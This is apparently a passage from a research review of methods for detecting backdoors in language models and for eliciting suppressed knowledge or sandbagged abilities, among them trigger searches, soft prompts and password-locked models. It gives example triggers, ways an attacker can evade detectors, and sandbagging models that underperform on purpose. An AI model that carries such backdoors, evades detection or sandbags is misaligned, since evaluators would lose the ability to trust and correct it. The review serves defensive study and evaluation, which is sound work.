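Hughes and colleagues tested newer models and gave the auditor less information. They planted backdoors in six models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data, no example triggers and no trusted clean model. The behaviours included an exaggeratedly negative tone and answering requests the model would normally refuse. The triggers ranged from the single token "pls" to a style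 of slang.

GCG searched for five-token suffixes and never recovered a planted trigger. Neither did a variant whose loss also rewarded changes in the model's internal representation of the behaviour. Both methods instead found generic strings that overcame the model's refusals without using the backdoor. Plain GCG optimised for the opening "Sure, here is". That target suits a backdoor that stops refusals better than one that changes the tone, so plain GCG's failures on the tone backdoors are weaker evidence against it.

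A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. Of all the candidates, the planted trigger produced the behaviour most often in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and it was among the top three in 17. The auditor had some help, because the trigger was on the list and every candidate went into the position used in training. This help is modest for a one-token trigger, since scanning a whole vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take only about six times as long, but the method would fail without it for a trigger of several tokens, because there would be too many candidates to list.

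Many tokens that nobody had planted also triggered the hidden behaviour. In one Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that made it label unsafe messages as safe, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Backdoors tied to a meaning spread more predictably. After training on various names for Joe Biden, Llama-3.1-8B also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases.

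This is probably partly because the triggers were planted crudely. In a companion post on LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that simple fine-tuning often damages models so visibly that nobody would deploy them. A more careful attacker might leave fewer stray tokens that also set off the hidden behaviour, which would make a one-token trigger easier to spot in a scan.

To separate planted triggers from generic strings, they turned to curvature, which describes how a gradient itself changes. GCG measures how the loss changes with the input. Their method measures how the input changes the influence of the model's weights on a behaviour. If B is the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x the input, the method estimates the size of

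M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The size, written σ₁, is the largest singular value of M, meaning the most that M can stretch a vector of length one. For each candidate string c, the method then computes

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A ratio well below 1 suggests that the candidate has disconnected refusal from the weights that normally produce it. Hughes and colleagues expected planted triggers to do this more sharply than generic strings, which would only weaken the refusal signal. They report that a scan combining the ratio with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and its variant. *ToxScreen* reports that discarding every candidate with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

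The 42% does not isolate the benefit of curvature, because the scan ranks candidates from a prepared list while GCG has to build a string, and *ToxScreen* shows that a list can do well without curvature. Still, the comparison suggests that lowering the loss further is not enough to find the planted trigger.

Two other methods from 2026 look for traces left in a model when a trigger is planted. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat poisoned training examples it has memorised, then uses them to reconstruct working triggers. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues object that it assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, and so doesn't extend to triggers that change position.

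*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes scoring every token in the vocabulary from the weights of the model's early layers, without trying any inputs. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into four tokens, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152. The other three tokens still have about 119 trillion possible combinations. Knowing one token would help most if adding another correct one lowered the loss.

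### What a continuous search could change

A soft prompt search may succeed where a text search finds nothing, because it is not limited to real tokens. It also recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it never has to estimate the effect of a large change.

A soft prompt can still follow a misleading slope. In the example with the narrow dip at 2, a soft prompt that started at 0 would also move left, away from the trigger. A real soft prompt has thousands of numbers to adjust, so it may reach a low loss by another route, but measuring how often that gives it an advantage over text search would require head-to-head tests on planted backdoors.

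If the search fails because it finds a generic input, using continuous vectors does not help and probably makes the problem worse. The loss depends only on the output, and allowing any vector adds a huge number of inputs that could produce that output. For example, if an evaluator is looking for a backdoor that switches a model to German, vectors with the same effect as the instruction "answer in German" would bring the loss close to zero, even on a clean model. Hughes and colleagues give the similar example of the prompt "Respond Spanish:", which they say works rather like a backdoor, although nobody would worry about it.

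A soft prompt also contains no words that the evaluator could search for in the training data, and converting its vectors to words may destroy their effect. That matters less if the evaluator only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor. Straznickas and colleagues expect this to be much easier than recovering the trigger, and the TrojAI results support them. In the programme's April 2024 round for language models, two teams reached an AUC of 1.00, meaning their methods scored every poisoned model above every clean one. The AUC did not depend on whether the strings the teams found matched the planted triggers.

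To detect a backdoor this way, an auditor needs to know how clean models respond to the same search, because a string that works equally well on a clean model is not evidence of a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, some planted triggers were clear outliers in the backdoored model, while the matching clean model had no comparable outlier. But Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an auditor will have a trusted clean version for comparison.

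## Can soft prompts detect a planted backdoor?

Soft prompts can detect many planted backdoors in models that sort text into a few categories. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that identified 86% of the backdoored models tested and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the clean ones. The search compares a model's possible answers with each other, so the evaluator doesn't need a clean version of the model. But it requires a fixed list of possible answers, and there is little evidence on whether soft prompts can detect backdoors in models that write free text.

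### An answer that is too easy to reach

Suppose a model sorts questions into seven topics, and someone has planted a backdoor that makes it answer "politics" when a trigger is present. An evaluator who knows neither the trigger nor the target can optimise an input for each topic that makes the model assign questions about other subjects to it. Such an input should be much easier to find for politics than for the other six topics, because the search can exploit the backdoor as well as the features that the model naturally associates with politics.

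Wang, Yao and colleagues used this idea in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a detector for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model give that label to any image, and flags a label whose patch is abnormally small. For text, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that minimises the same loss used to train a universal soft prompt. The evaluator runs the search once for each class, using clean examples from all the other classes.

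An answer can also be easy to reach when nobody has planted a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives the example of image models that learn to associate cows with grass. A search for a "cow" trigger in such a model might return a patch of grass. These natural triggers caused many false alarms in the TrojAI programme, and the equivalent problem in text was serious.

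### PICCOLO and DBS

Two detectors from 2022, PICCOLO and DBS, applied the approach to language models that classify text. Both feed the model a weighted blend of word embeddings, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. The blend is a kind of soft prompt, but it must stay within the range of real words' embeddings.

PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. After the search, it takes the most probable words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. According to the TrojAI report, PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, roughly half of them backdoored.

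DBS tries to turn the blend into real tokens during the search. It gives each token i a score sᵢ and computes the token's weight in the blend as

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where T is called the temperature. With two tokens that score 1 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73. At a temperature of 0.1, the second token's weight is 0.99995, so the blend is practically that token. Starting at a low temperature makes the loss so uneven that the search gets stuck, so DBS lowers the temperature as it goes.

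Yan and colleagues ran both detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI programme. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones, while DBS caught 69% and wrongly flagged 17%. They then planted their own backdoors and varied the intensity of the training. In 12 of 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger, both lighter and heavier training made the backdoor harder to detect than ordinary training did.

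Light training left the loss high even at the true trigger, at about 5.0 instead of 0.6 in one case, so the trigger might not have been identified even if a search had reached it. Heavy training removed most of the gradient around the trigger. An attacker can therefore make detection harder just by changing the training settings. *CLIBE* (2024), which introduces a rival detector, reports that PICCOLO and DBS often perform poorly when the trigger is a writing style instead of particular words.

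### Words that naturally suggest the answer

Li and colleagues trained Flan-T5-small, a small Google model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Tell me seriously." to some negative reviews and labelled those reviews positive. These poisoned examples made up 0.5% of the data, but adding the trigger to the negative reviews in the test set made the model label all of them positive.

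To score a candidate trigger z for a target class t, they first used

M_t(z) = average of [p(s | x, i, z) − p(t | x, i, z)]

Here x is a clean review from another class, s is its correct class and i is the instruction asking for the sentiment. M_t is close to 1 if the model stays confident in the correct answer and close to −1 if the candidate makes the model confident in the target. Li and colleagues call −M_t the margin, so a strong trigger has a large margin. They took the idea from an image detector based on the hypothesis that models become unusually confident when the input contains a planted trigger.

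On this score alone, "seriously" ranked only 830th among about 30,000 tokens. The highest-ranked tokens included words such as "Effective" and "infectious", which make a review sound more positive with or without a backdoor. The full trigger ranked only 1,892nd among the three-token strings in the search.

The margin didn't distinguish the poisoned model from a clean one either. The best three-token string had a margin of 0.999 in the poisoned model and 0.997 in the clean one. A backdoor that turns reviews positive doesn't stand out if praise alone can do the same to almost any review.

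Filtering out words that the poisoned model assigns to the target class on their own would probably have removed part of the trigger, because the model gave "seriously" alone a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive. A milder filter would leave in too many ordinary positive words.

### Penalising the natural route

Li and colleagues instead added a penalty for candidates that change the model's internal state in the way that ordinary evidence for the target class would:

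C_t(z) = average of cos[φ(x, i, z) − φ(x, i), φ(x′, i) − φ(x, i)]

In the film-review example, x is a negative review, x′ is a positive one, and φ is the list of one layer's activations at the last token. The first difference is the shift the candidate causes. The second is the shift that would turn the negative review's activations into the positive review's. Their cosine is 1 if the two shifts point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

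A word like "Effective" moves a negative review's activations towards those of a positive review. The planted phrase seems to change the answer by a different route, since its most common cosines were slightly negative. The search therefore minimises

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λC_t(z)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 50, the ranking changed completely:

| Token | M_t | C_t | Rank by M_t | Rank by J_t |
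|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The combined score, where lower is better, is 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 for "Effective" and 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 for "seriously". M_t ranges from −1 to 1, so with a weight of 50, a difference of more than 0.04 in C_t outweighs any possible difference in M_t. The new ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the penalty.

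### Adding one vector at a time

Li and colleagues built two detectors on this score. The continuous version optimises a soft prompt, and the discrete version searches over real tokens. For each class, the continuous version works as follows:

1. Place one vector of zeros after the review and the instruction.
2. Run 200 steps of gradient descent on J_t, changing only this vector.
3. Fix the vector, add another one and optimise it in the same way.
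4. Stop when a new vector improves the score by no more than 5%, and discard that vector.
5. Record the margin −M_t that the finished soft prompt achieves.

The evaluator doesn't have to choose the soft prompt's length in advance, because the search adds vectors only while they help. But it optimises them one at a time, so it may miss a combination that works only as a whole.

The penalty guides the search, but the final decision depends on the margin alone. With at least five classes, the detector takes the class with the largest margin and fits a distribution to the margins of the others. If G is the fraction of this distribution below the largest margin and K is the number of classes, it reports a backdoor when

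1 − G^(K−1) < 0.05

With seven classes, the detector reports a backdoor if the largest margin exceeds about 99.1% of the fitted distribution. Two classes are too few for this comparison, so in that case it reports a backdoor if the larger margin is above 0.9.

The evaluator also has to choose λ and the layer where the penalty applies. Li and colleagues make 20 copies of the suspect model. They train ten of them further on clean examples and plant a backdoor with a known trigger, "nb cf", in the other ten. They then pick the λ that detects the most known backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the supposedly clean copies.

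This avoids the need for a clean model from elsewhere, but if the suspect model is backdoored, its "clean" copies may be backdoored too. The procedure would then count correct detections as false alarms and might favour a λ that misses the original backdoor. The detectors worked well in the main experiments with λ = 30, so the problem can't have been severe there.

The discrete version scores every token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each of the other tokens to those 20, at every position, and repeats the process. Building a three-token sequence takes the equivalent of about 101 passes through the vocabulary for each class. For the Qwen models, Li and colleagues shortened each pass by cutting the vocabulary from over 150,000 tokens to the about 58,000 that occur in English text.

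### Detections and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two Flan-T5 models on film reviews and on questions with seven possible topics. The planted trigger was either the phrase "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb". For some models, they added the trigger to examples from outside the target class and labelled these falsely. For the rest, they added it only to examples that already belonged to the target class, so the labels were true.

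They trained ten poisoned models for each setting and counted a detection only if the detector also named the right target class. For Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, the results on the seven topics were:

| Models tested | Continuous | Discrete | Discrete, margin only | Discrete, simpler penalty | DBS | PICCOLO | CLIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me seriously", true labels | 8 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
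| "Tell me seriously", false labels | 8 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| "mb", true labels | 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| "mb", false labels | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten clean models (false alarms) | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The simpler penalty compares the candidate's shift with the activations of the target examples, without subtracting the original text's activations. It nearly matched the full penalty on "mb" but did much worse on the ordinary phrase.

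For Flan-T5-small on film reviews, Li and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned training examples. Each pair of numbers gives the detections at the low and the high share, again out of ten:

| Models tested | Continuous | Discrete | Discrete, margin only | Discrete, simpler penalty | DBS | PICCOLO | CLIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me seriously", true labels | 9 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 8 | 0 / 1 |
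| "Tell me seriously", false labels | 8 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 0 / 2 |
| "mb", true labels | 8 / 9 | 9 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 8 | 1 / 2 | 8 / 9 | 0 / 2 |
| "mb", false labels | 7 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 7 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 |
| Ten clean models (false alarms) | 1 | 0 | 10 | – | 7 | 0 | 10 |

Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, the continuous version identified 412 of 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10 of 80 clean ones. The discrete version identified 448 and wrongly flagged 5. Li and colleagues suspect that the continuous version does slightly worse because nothing keeps its vectors close to real tokens.

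PICCOLO's results depended heavily on the task. It identified 70% of the backdoored models that classified film reviews, but only 22% of those that sorted questions by topic. On film reviews with Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model in the test, PICCOLO tied with the continuous version at 71 of 80 and raised no false alarms. Li and colleagues adapted the older detectors themselves and changed some of their settings, so other settings might have given better results.

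The false-alarm rates are rough, since each comes from only ten clean models. A detector that wrongly flags 26% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of ten. The tests also covered only two main triggers, neither of which suggested the target class.

### A trigger that both versions missed

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that naturally suggests the target. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-0.6B and film reviews. When the trigger was "magnificent", the continuous version still detected the backdoor in eight of ten models, and the discrete version detected it in all ten. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither version detected the backdoor in any model, even though the trigger worked every time.

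The penalty presumably steered both searches away from such words, but that doesn't explain why one positive word was detectable and two were not. Li and colleagues argue that the stronger attack is less of a threat because it is less stealthy. Other positive words also began to set off the backdoor. Twenty of them, including "outstanding" and "delightful", turned a median of 42% of negative reviews positive, compared with 13% in the models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger.

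A filter that flags out-of-place words also removed both parts of the trigger, but it lowered accuracy on clean reviews by four percentage points. The filter is a reasonable defence for a model already in use. It doesn't help an evaluator who has to decide beforehand whether the model has a backdoor, and the detector would have passed all ten models.

### Detecting a backdoor and recovering its trigger

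The two versions differ most in speed. On film reviews with Qwen3-0.6B, the continuous version took 20 minutes per model on one Nvidia A100 processor, while the discrete version took 1,400 minutes, or over 23 hours. Choosing λ adds to both times. Testing a single value on all 20 copies would take nearly seven hours with the continuous version.

The slower search also recovers the trigger. On the seven-topic task with Qwen3-4B, where the trigger was "Tell me seriously", it recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens across the ten models trained with true labels, and all 30 across the ten trained with false labels. DBS and PICCOLO recovered at most two of the 30 in either setting. The slower search also recovered the trigger "mb" from all 20 models that had it.

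In these experiments, searching over real tokens was slightly more accurate and recovered the trigger, while the soft prompt was 70 times faster. An evaluator could run the soft prompt on every model and the token search only on the class the soft prompt flags. With seven classes, the token search would then take about a seventh as long.

A detector can correctly identify a backdoored model without finding the trigger. *ParaFuzz* (2023) reports that the strings PICCOLO returns usually look nothing like the planted trigger. In Li and colleagues' tests, PICCOLO identified 39 of the 40 Qwen3-0.6B film-review models with the trigger "mb", even though it could not have returned that token, which was missing from its vocabulary.

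A recovered trigger can be used, for example, to find poisoned examples in the training data or to block inputs that contain it. The same group had already tried to recover triggers without continuous search in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They argued that gradients could not guide a search over text because its tokens are discrete. They built triggers from real tokens and penalised candidates whose activations resembled those of the target class. For each class, they also excluded about 3,000 tokens that the original model already associated with that class.

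The experiment used five backdoored and five clean versions of Flan-T5-small. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in another. Two detection measures separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but the boundary was chosen using the same ten models, so the result provides little evidence about error rates on new ones.

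Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use a language model to propose triggers and reward it according to the suspect model's loss. They aim to remove the backdoor by training on these triggers, and a working substitute for the original trigger may be enough for that.

### Models that write free text

Li and colleagues' detectors apply only to classifiers whose answers are single tokens from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative". The researchers expect the method to extend to fixed lists of longer answers, by computing the probability of each whole answer from its tokens. They call models that can write anything the hardest case and leave them to future work.

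A model that writes free text has no natural list of answers to compare. An evaluator who suspects a backdoor that switches the model to German could make a list by optimising a separate soft prompt for each of several languages, such as German, French and Spanish. A backdoor might make German unusually easy to elicit, but so might training on more German than the other languages. Ordinary positive words caused the same problem in the film reviews.

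If the evaluator doesn't know the target output either, the search has to find both the trigger and the output. In a test described in the TrojAI report, five older methods adapted for this, including GCG and DBS, searched for a ten-token trigger and a twenty-token output together. They reached an average AUC of only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the loss in such searches fluctuates too much for them to settle on a trigger or an output.

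BAIT, a detector from the TrojAI programme, did much better by searching for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "Click this link for more information". Training on that sentence also teaches the model to predict each word from the ones before it. Given an ordinary prompt and the word "Click", the model may complete the sentence without the trigger.

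BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response and looks for continuations that are highly probable after many unrelated prompts. It averages the probabilities of the later tokens and flags the model if the average exceeds 0.9. In the same comparison, it reached an average AUC of 0.98. The full test covered 125 models, including three closed models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients, so it can work where a soft prompt search is impossible.

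The targets in that test were mostly fixed sentences or commands. A backdoor that switches the model to German produces different text for every question, so BAIT has no single sentence to reconstruct. On models that write code, BAIT both misses backdoors and flags clean models, because code is highly structured. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that an attacker can also evade BAIT by training the model to use parts of the target sentence in normal answers.

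That study proposes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, which requires only text access. The method detected backdoors in five of the six model architectures, but only 19% of the individual prompts that should have revealed a backdoor did so. It also produced two false positives.

Finding the trigger itself remains difficult in these models. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a search for tokens that cause an internal anomaly linked to the backdoor. When the true trigger was on a list of 192 candidates, it ranked first in every backdoored model. But searches that built a trigger token by token from random starting points never recovered it, because the score hardly changed until the string resembled the trigger.

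To find a backdoor, a soft prompt needs a gradient that leads towards the backdoored behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would find one in a model that writes free text. SANDE and BEEAR optimise continuous vectors in such models, but to remove backdoors. The tests that show soft prompts detecting backdoors reliably all used classifiers.

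## Can soft prompts recover suppressed knowledge and concealed abilities?

Soft prompts can recover some of the knowledge that a model seems to have lost in unlearning. In one test, they raised a model's score on questions about Harry Potter from 3.6% to 30.9%, though asking each question 100 times without a soft prompt did nearly as well. There is much less evidence on concealed abilities. Three studies of password-locked and sandbagging models, published between 2024 and 2026, used methods such as text prompts and fine-tuning, but none lists soft prompts among its techniques.

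### Questions about Harry Potter

*Soft Prompt Threats* ran this test on the Llama 2 model that had been trained to unlearn Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, and the model's answer counted as correct if it contained the right keyword. GPT-4 also wrote an agreeable opening for each answer, such as "Certainly, the spider is named", that did not contain the answer itself. The search used these openings as its targets.

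Without a soft prompt, the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the questions and the unlearned model answered 3.6%, or two of the 55. Asked for Hermione's last name, the unlearned model replied that she does not appear in *The Hunger Games*. It called Hagrid's giant spider Sprinkles. With a soft prompt, it produced a rambling answer full of emoji that eventually gave the spider's real name, Aragog.

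The table gives the percentage of questions answered under each kind of soft prompt:

| Soft prompt | Answers taken from | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Last layer | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Individual | All layers | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Universal | Last layer | 25.5 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
| Universal | All layers | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

A model normally produces text from its last layer. Schwinn and colleagues also converted the activations of earlier layers into words, in case those layers held knowledge that was lost before the output. The best score, 30.9%, counts answers from any layer. The last layer alone scored 25.5%, which is the relevant figure for what the model will actually write.

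Adding more vectors never improved the results in this test and usually made them worse. The decline was steeper on questions that weren't used to optimise the prompt. Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal soft prompt on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the other 42. They got answers to ten of those from the last layer with one vector, but to only three with 20 vectors.

The ten correct answers are good evidence that some knowledge had survived, because the search used neither those questions nor any of the answers. With a single vector optimised on half of the questions, the model answered only four of the remaining 28 correctly, but there were so few questions that the difference could easily be due to chance.

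### A hundred tries at each question

All of the soft prompt scores above are cumulative success rates. Each search ran for 100 updates, and the model answered after every one. A question counted as solved if any of the answers was right:

CU = questions with at least one correct answer / all questions

Schwinn and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should not reveal sensitive information however many times someone asks. That standard is sensible for privacy, but it makes a weak elicitation method look strong. A model that answers correctly only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 100 tries. The standard also ignores wrong answers. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have 100 responses to choose from and no way of telling which was right.

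The scores of 3.6% and 34.5% without a soft prompt come from one answer per question, while the soft prompt scores come from 100 tries. The difference in tries is even larger when all 32 of the model's layers are counted, because 100 updates then produce up to 3,200 pieces of text per question.

Schwinn and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 answers to each question without a soft prompt, choosing every token at random from the ten most likely. The cumulative success rate depended on the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. It was 7.3% at a temperature of 0.1, 27.8% at 2 and 9.1% at 10. The best rate was higher than the 25.5% that soft prompts achieved from the last layer.

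With soft prompts and sampling combined, the unlearned model scored 38.2%, more than the original model's 34.5%. The original would probably also have scored higher with 100 tries, so this does not mean that the unlearned model knew more.

Soft prompts look better when one compares individual answers, though most of their answers were still wrong. On average, 3.6% of the sampled answers were right, compared with 9.7% of the answers from soft prompts that had produced the agreeable opening.

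The opening itself may also have helped, because after "Certainly, the spider is named", a model is more likely to give a name than to start talking about another book. Schwinn and colleagues report no test of the opening without the vectors, so their results don't show how much the vectors added.

### Made-up facts

Schwinn and colleagues ran a second test with TOFU, an unlearning benchmark of fictitious facts, which a model can have learned only from the benchmark's training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on this data and then used two methods to make it unlearn 1% of the data. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the text to be forgotten. Gradient difference does the same while keeping the loss low on the rest of the data.

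The answers were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a soft prompt, the model scored 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after gradient difference. With soft prompts, it scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and the number of vectors in the prompt made little difference. With universal soft prompts, it scored between 0.46 and 0.52 on questions that weren't used to find the prompts.

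These scores don't show how many facts were recovered. If the correct answer is "The author was born in Lisbon", then "The author was born in Madrid" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83. A soft prompt could raise the score considerably by restoring the style of the answers without the facts. Running the same search on a model that was never trained on the TOFU data would show how much of the increase comes from style, but Schwinn and colleagues don't report this control. They also give no repeated-sampling result for TOFU.

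### Undoing chat training

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken an ability. A pretrained language model continues the text it is given, and chat training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Nordby tested whether a soft prompt could reverse this change in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

He optimised soft prompts to help the chat version predict ordinary web text. He did the same for the pretrained version, which had learned from a somewhat different collection of text and could also improve by adapting to the new one. The losses were:

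| Vectors | Pretrained version | Chat version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

A soft prompt of 64 vectors reduced the difference between the chat and pretrained versions to about a third of its original size. The chat version needed only four vectors to beat the unprompted pretrained version, but that comparison favours the chat version, because four vectors also improved the pretrained version.

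Chat training had done little damage to begin with. A difference in loss of 0.0245 means that the chat version gave the correct next token about 2.4% less probability, on a geometric average. Nordby takes the result as support for the idea that fine-tuning is often shallow enough for an input to undo. The losses are consistent with that, but such a small effect is weak evidence about training that deliberately suppresses an ability.

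The model's outputs also show that the reversal was incomplete. In one example, a user who had forgotten someone's birthday asked how to tell them. The chat version gave advice. With a soft prompt, it ignored the question and wrote a new conversation, in which another user asked for project ideas for high-school students and received a list. It was continuing text as a pretrained model does, but still in the form of a chat.

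Nordby explains that the web text used in the search contained few formatted conversations, so the search did little to suppress the model's behaviour in them. An evaluator who wants a soft prompt to undo chat training in conversations should probably include conversations in the search.

### Knowing the answer and giving it in the right format

Soft prompts have a more practical use when a model has the knowledge to answer a question but loses marks for how it presents the answer. This problem is worst for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) tests soft prompts for this purpose on seven models and seven datasets.

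Erkan, in a blog post with the same title, gives the example of a school maths problem. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. A base model correctly worked out that Leigh had 16, but it did not put the number after four hash signs, as the benchmark required. It then went on to repeat the question and answer 8, so it received no credit.

Erkan and Boll's group placed ten vectors before each question and trained them for 80 steps on about 640 examples. The training takes about a minute and a half for a model with seven billion parameters. They kept it short so that the model would learn the format but not the subject.

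To check this, they measured knowledge and format separately. For multiple-choice questions, *knowledge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For open questions, it is the share on which a second language model finds the correct answer anywhere in the response. *Format-following accuracy* is the share of responses in the required form, correct or not.

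During training, format-following accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Multiple-choice formats took about 40 steps to learn and open-ended ones about 80. Erkan and colleagues report that soft prompts produced much higher benchmark scores than plain questions or prompts with a few worked examples. Even models already trained to follow instructions sometimes benefited.

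The flat knowledge scores suggest that the vectors taught the models few if any new facts, but the scoring of open questions is lenient. A base model that gives several answers gets full credit if one of them is right. If a soft prompt makes the model give a single answer that is right just as often, the model has improved but its score stays the same.

The method also helps developers choose between base models before training them further. Soft prompt scores predicted the models' ranking after that training more reliably than text prompt scores did. With text prompts, many base models scored close to zero, and Erkan notes that the ranking then defaulted to alphabetical order.

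If a soft prompt of ten vectors, trained for 80 steps, can greatly raise the score of a model that isn't hiding anything, a higher score is not evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues had the same problem with fine-tuning.

### Unlocking password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models to test fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and did not try soft prompts. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains little information.

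Fine-tuning a model on questions from one subject usually improved its answers in the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Reinforcement learning also often recovered the hidden abilities when Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations but could tell which answers were correct. It did badly in maths when the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved the problems, because there were too few correct answers to reward.

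A soft prompt search could use the same demonstrations as its targets. Password-locked models suit this test because a soft prompt that unlocks them is known to exist. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the start and end of the prompt, and the embeddings of those words in the same two places unlock the model. If a search with enough vectors in those positions failed to unlock it, the failure would be due to the search method.

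A success would prove less, because a soft prompt that unlocks one of these models might still fail on a model with stronger protection. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models to stay weak after wrong passwords, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", but took no special care to make them resist other prompts. They therefore consider the models poorly suited to testing prompt-based elicitation. The lock could also be fragile in other ways, since even fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly improved accuracy on two of the four tasks.

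### Triggers that people would not think to try

The two sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game had less obvious passwords. One, Cedar, performed at full strength only if the input began with a string of reserved tokens that its original training had never used. The other, Oak, underperformed on computer security puzzles when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation, but performed at full strength when they had two spaces.

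Cedar's mistakes looked like ordinary carelessness because it had learned to imitate a smaller Llama model. When asked how many musical instruments someone had, it wrote a list of eight entries and answered 8 instead of 11. The list counted five trombones as one and included four chairs, even though Cedar wrote that chairs are not instruments. The smaller model also got the question wrong.

People and language models are both unlikely to write a string of reserved tokens, so Cedar would have been a good test of soft prompts. But once the auditors could use gradients, they concentrated on fine-tuning. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried methods including adding noise to the model's activations and training detectors on them, but their summary of techniques does not mention soft prompts.

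Their fine-tuning results suggest that a soft prompt search should use correct answers to the test itself. Training the models on those answers restored full performance, but training them on correct answers to tasks where they were not sandbagging did not, and neither did training them not to refuse requests. A soft prompt optimised only on unrelated tasks might also fail.

### Newer open-weight models

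*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared elicitation methods on four more recent models. A prompt gave each model an incentive to answer incorrectly, and the evaluators tried to raise the model's accuracy with that prompt still in place.

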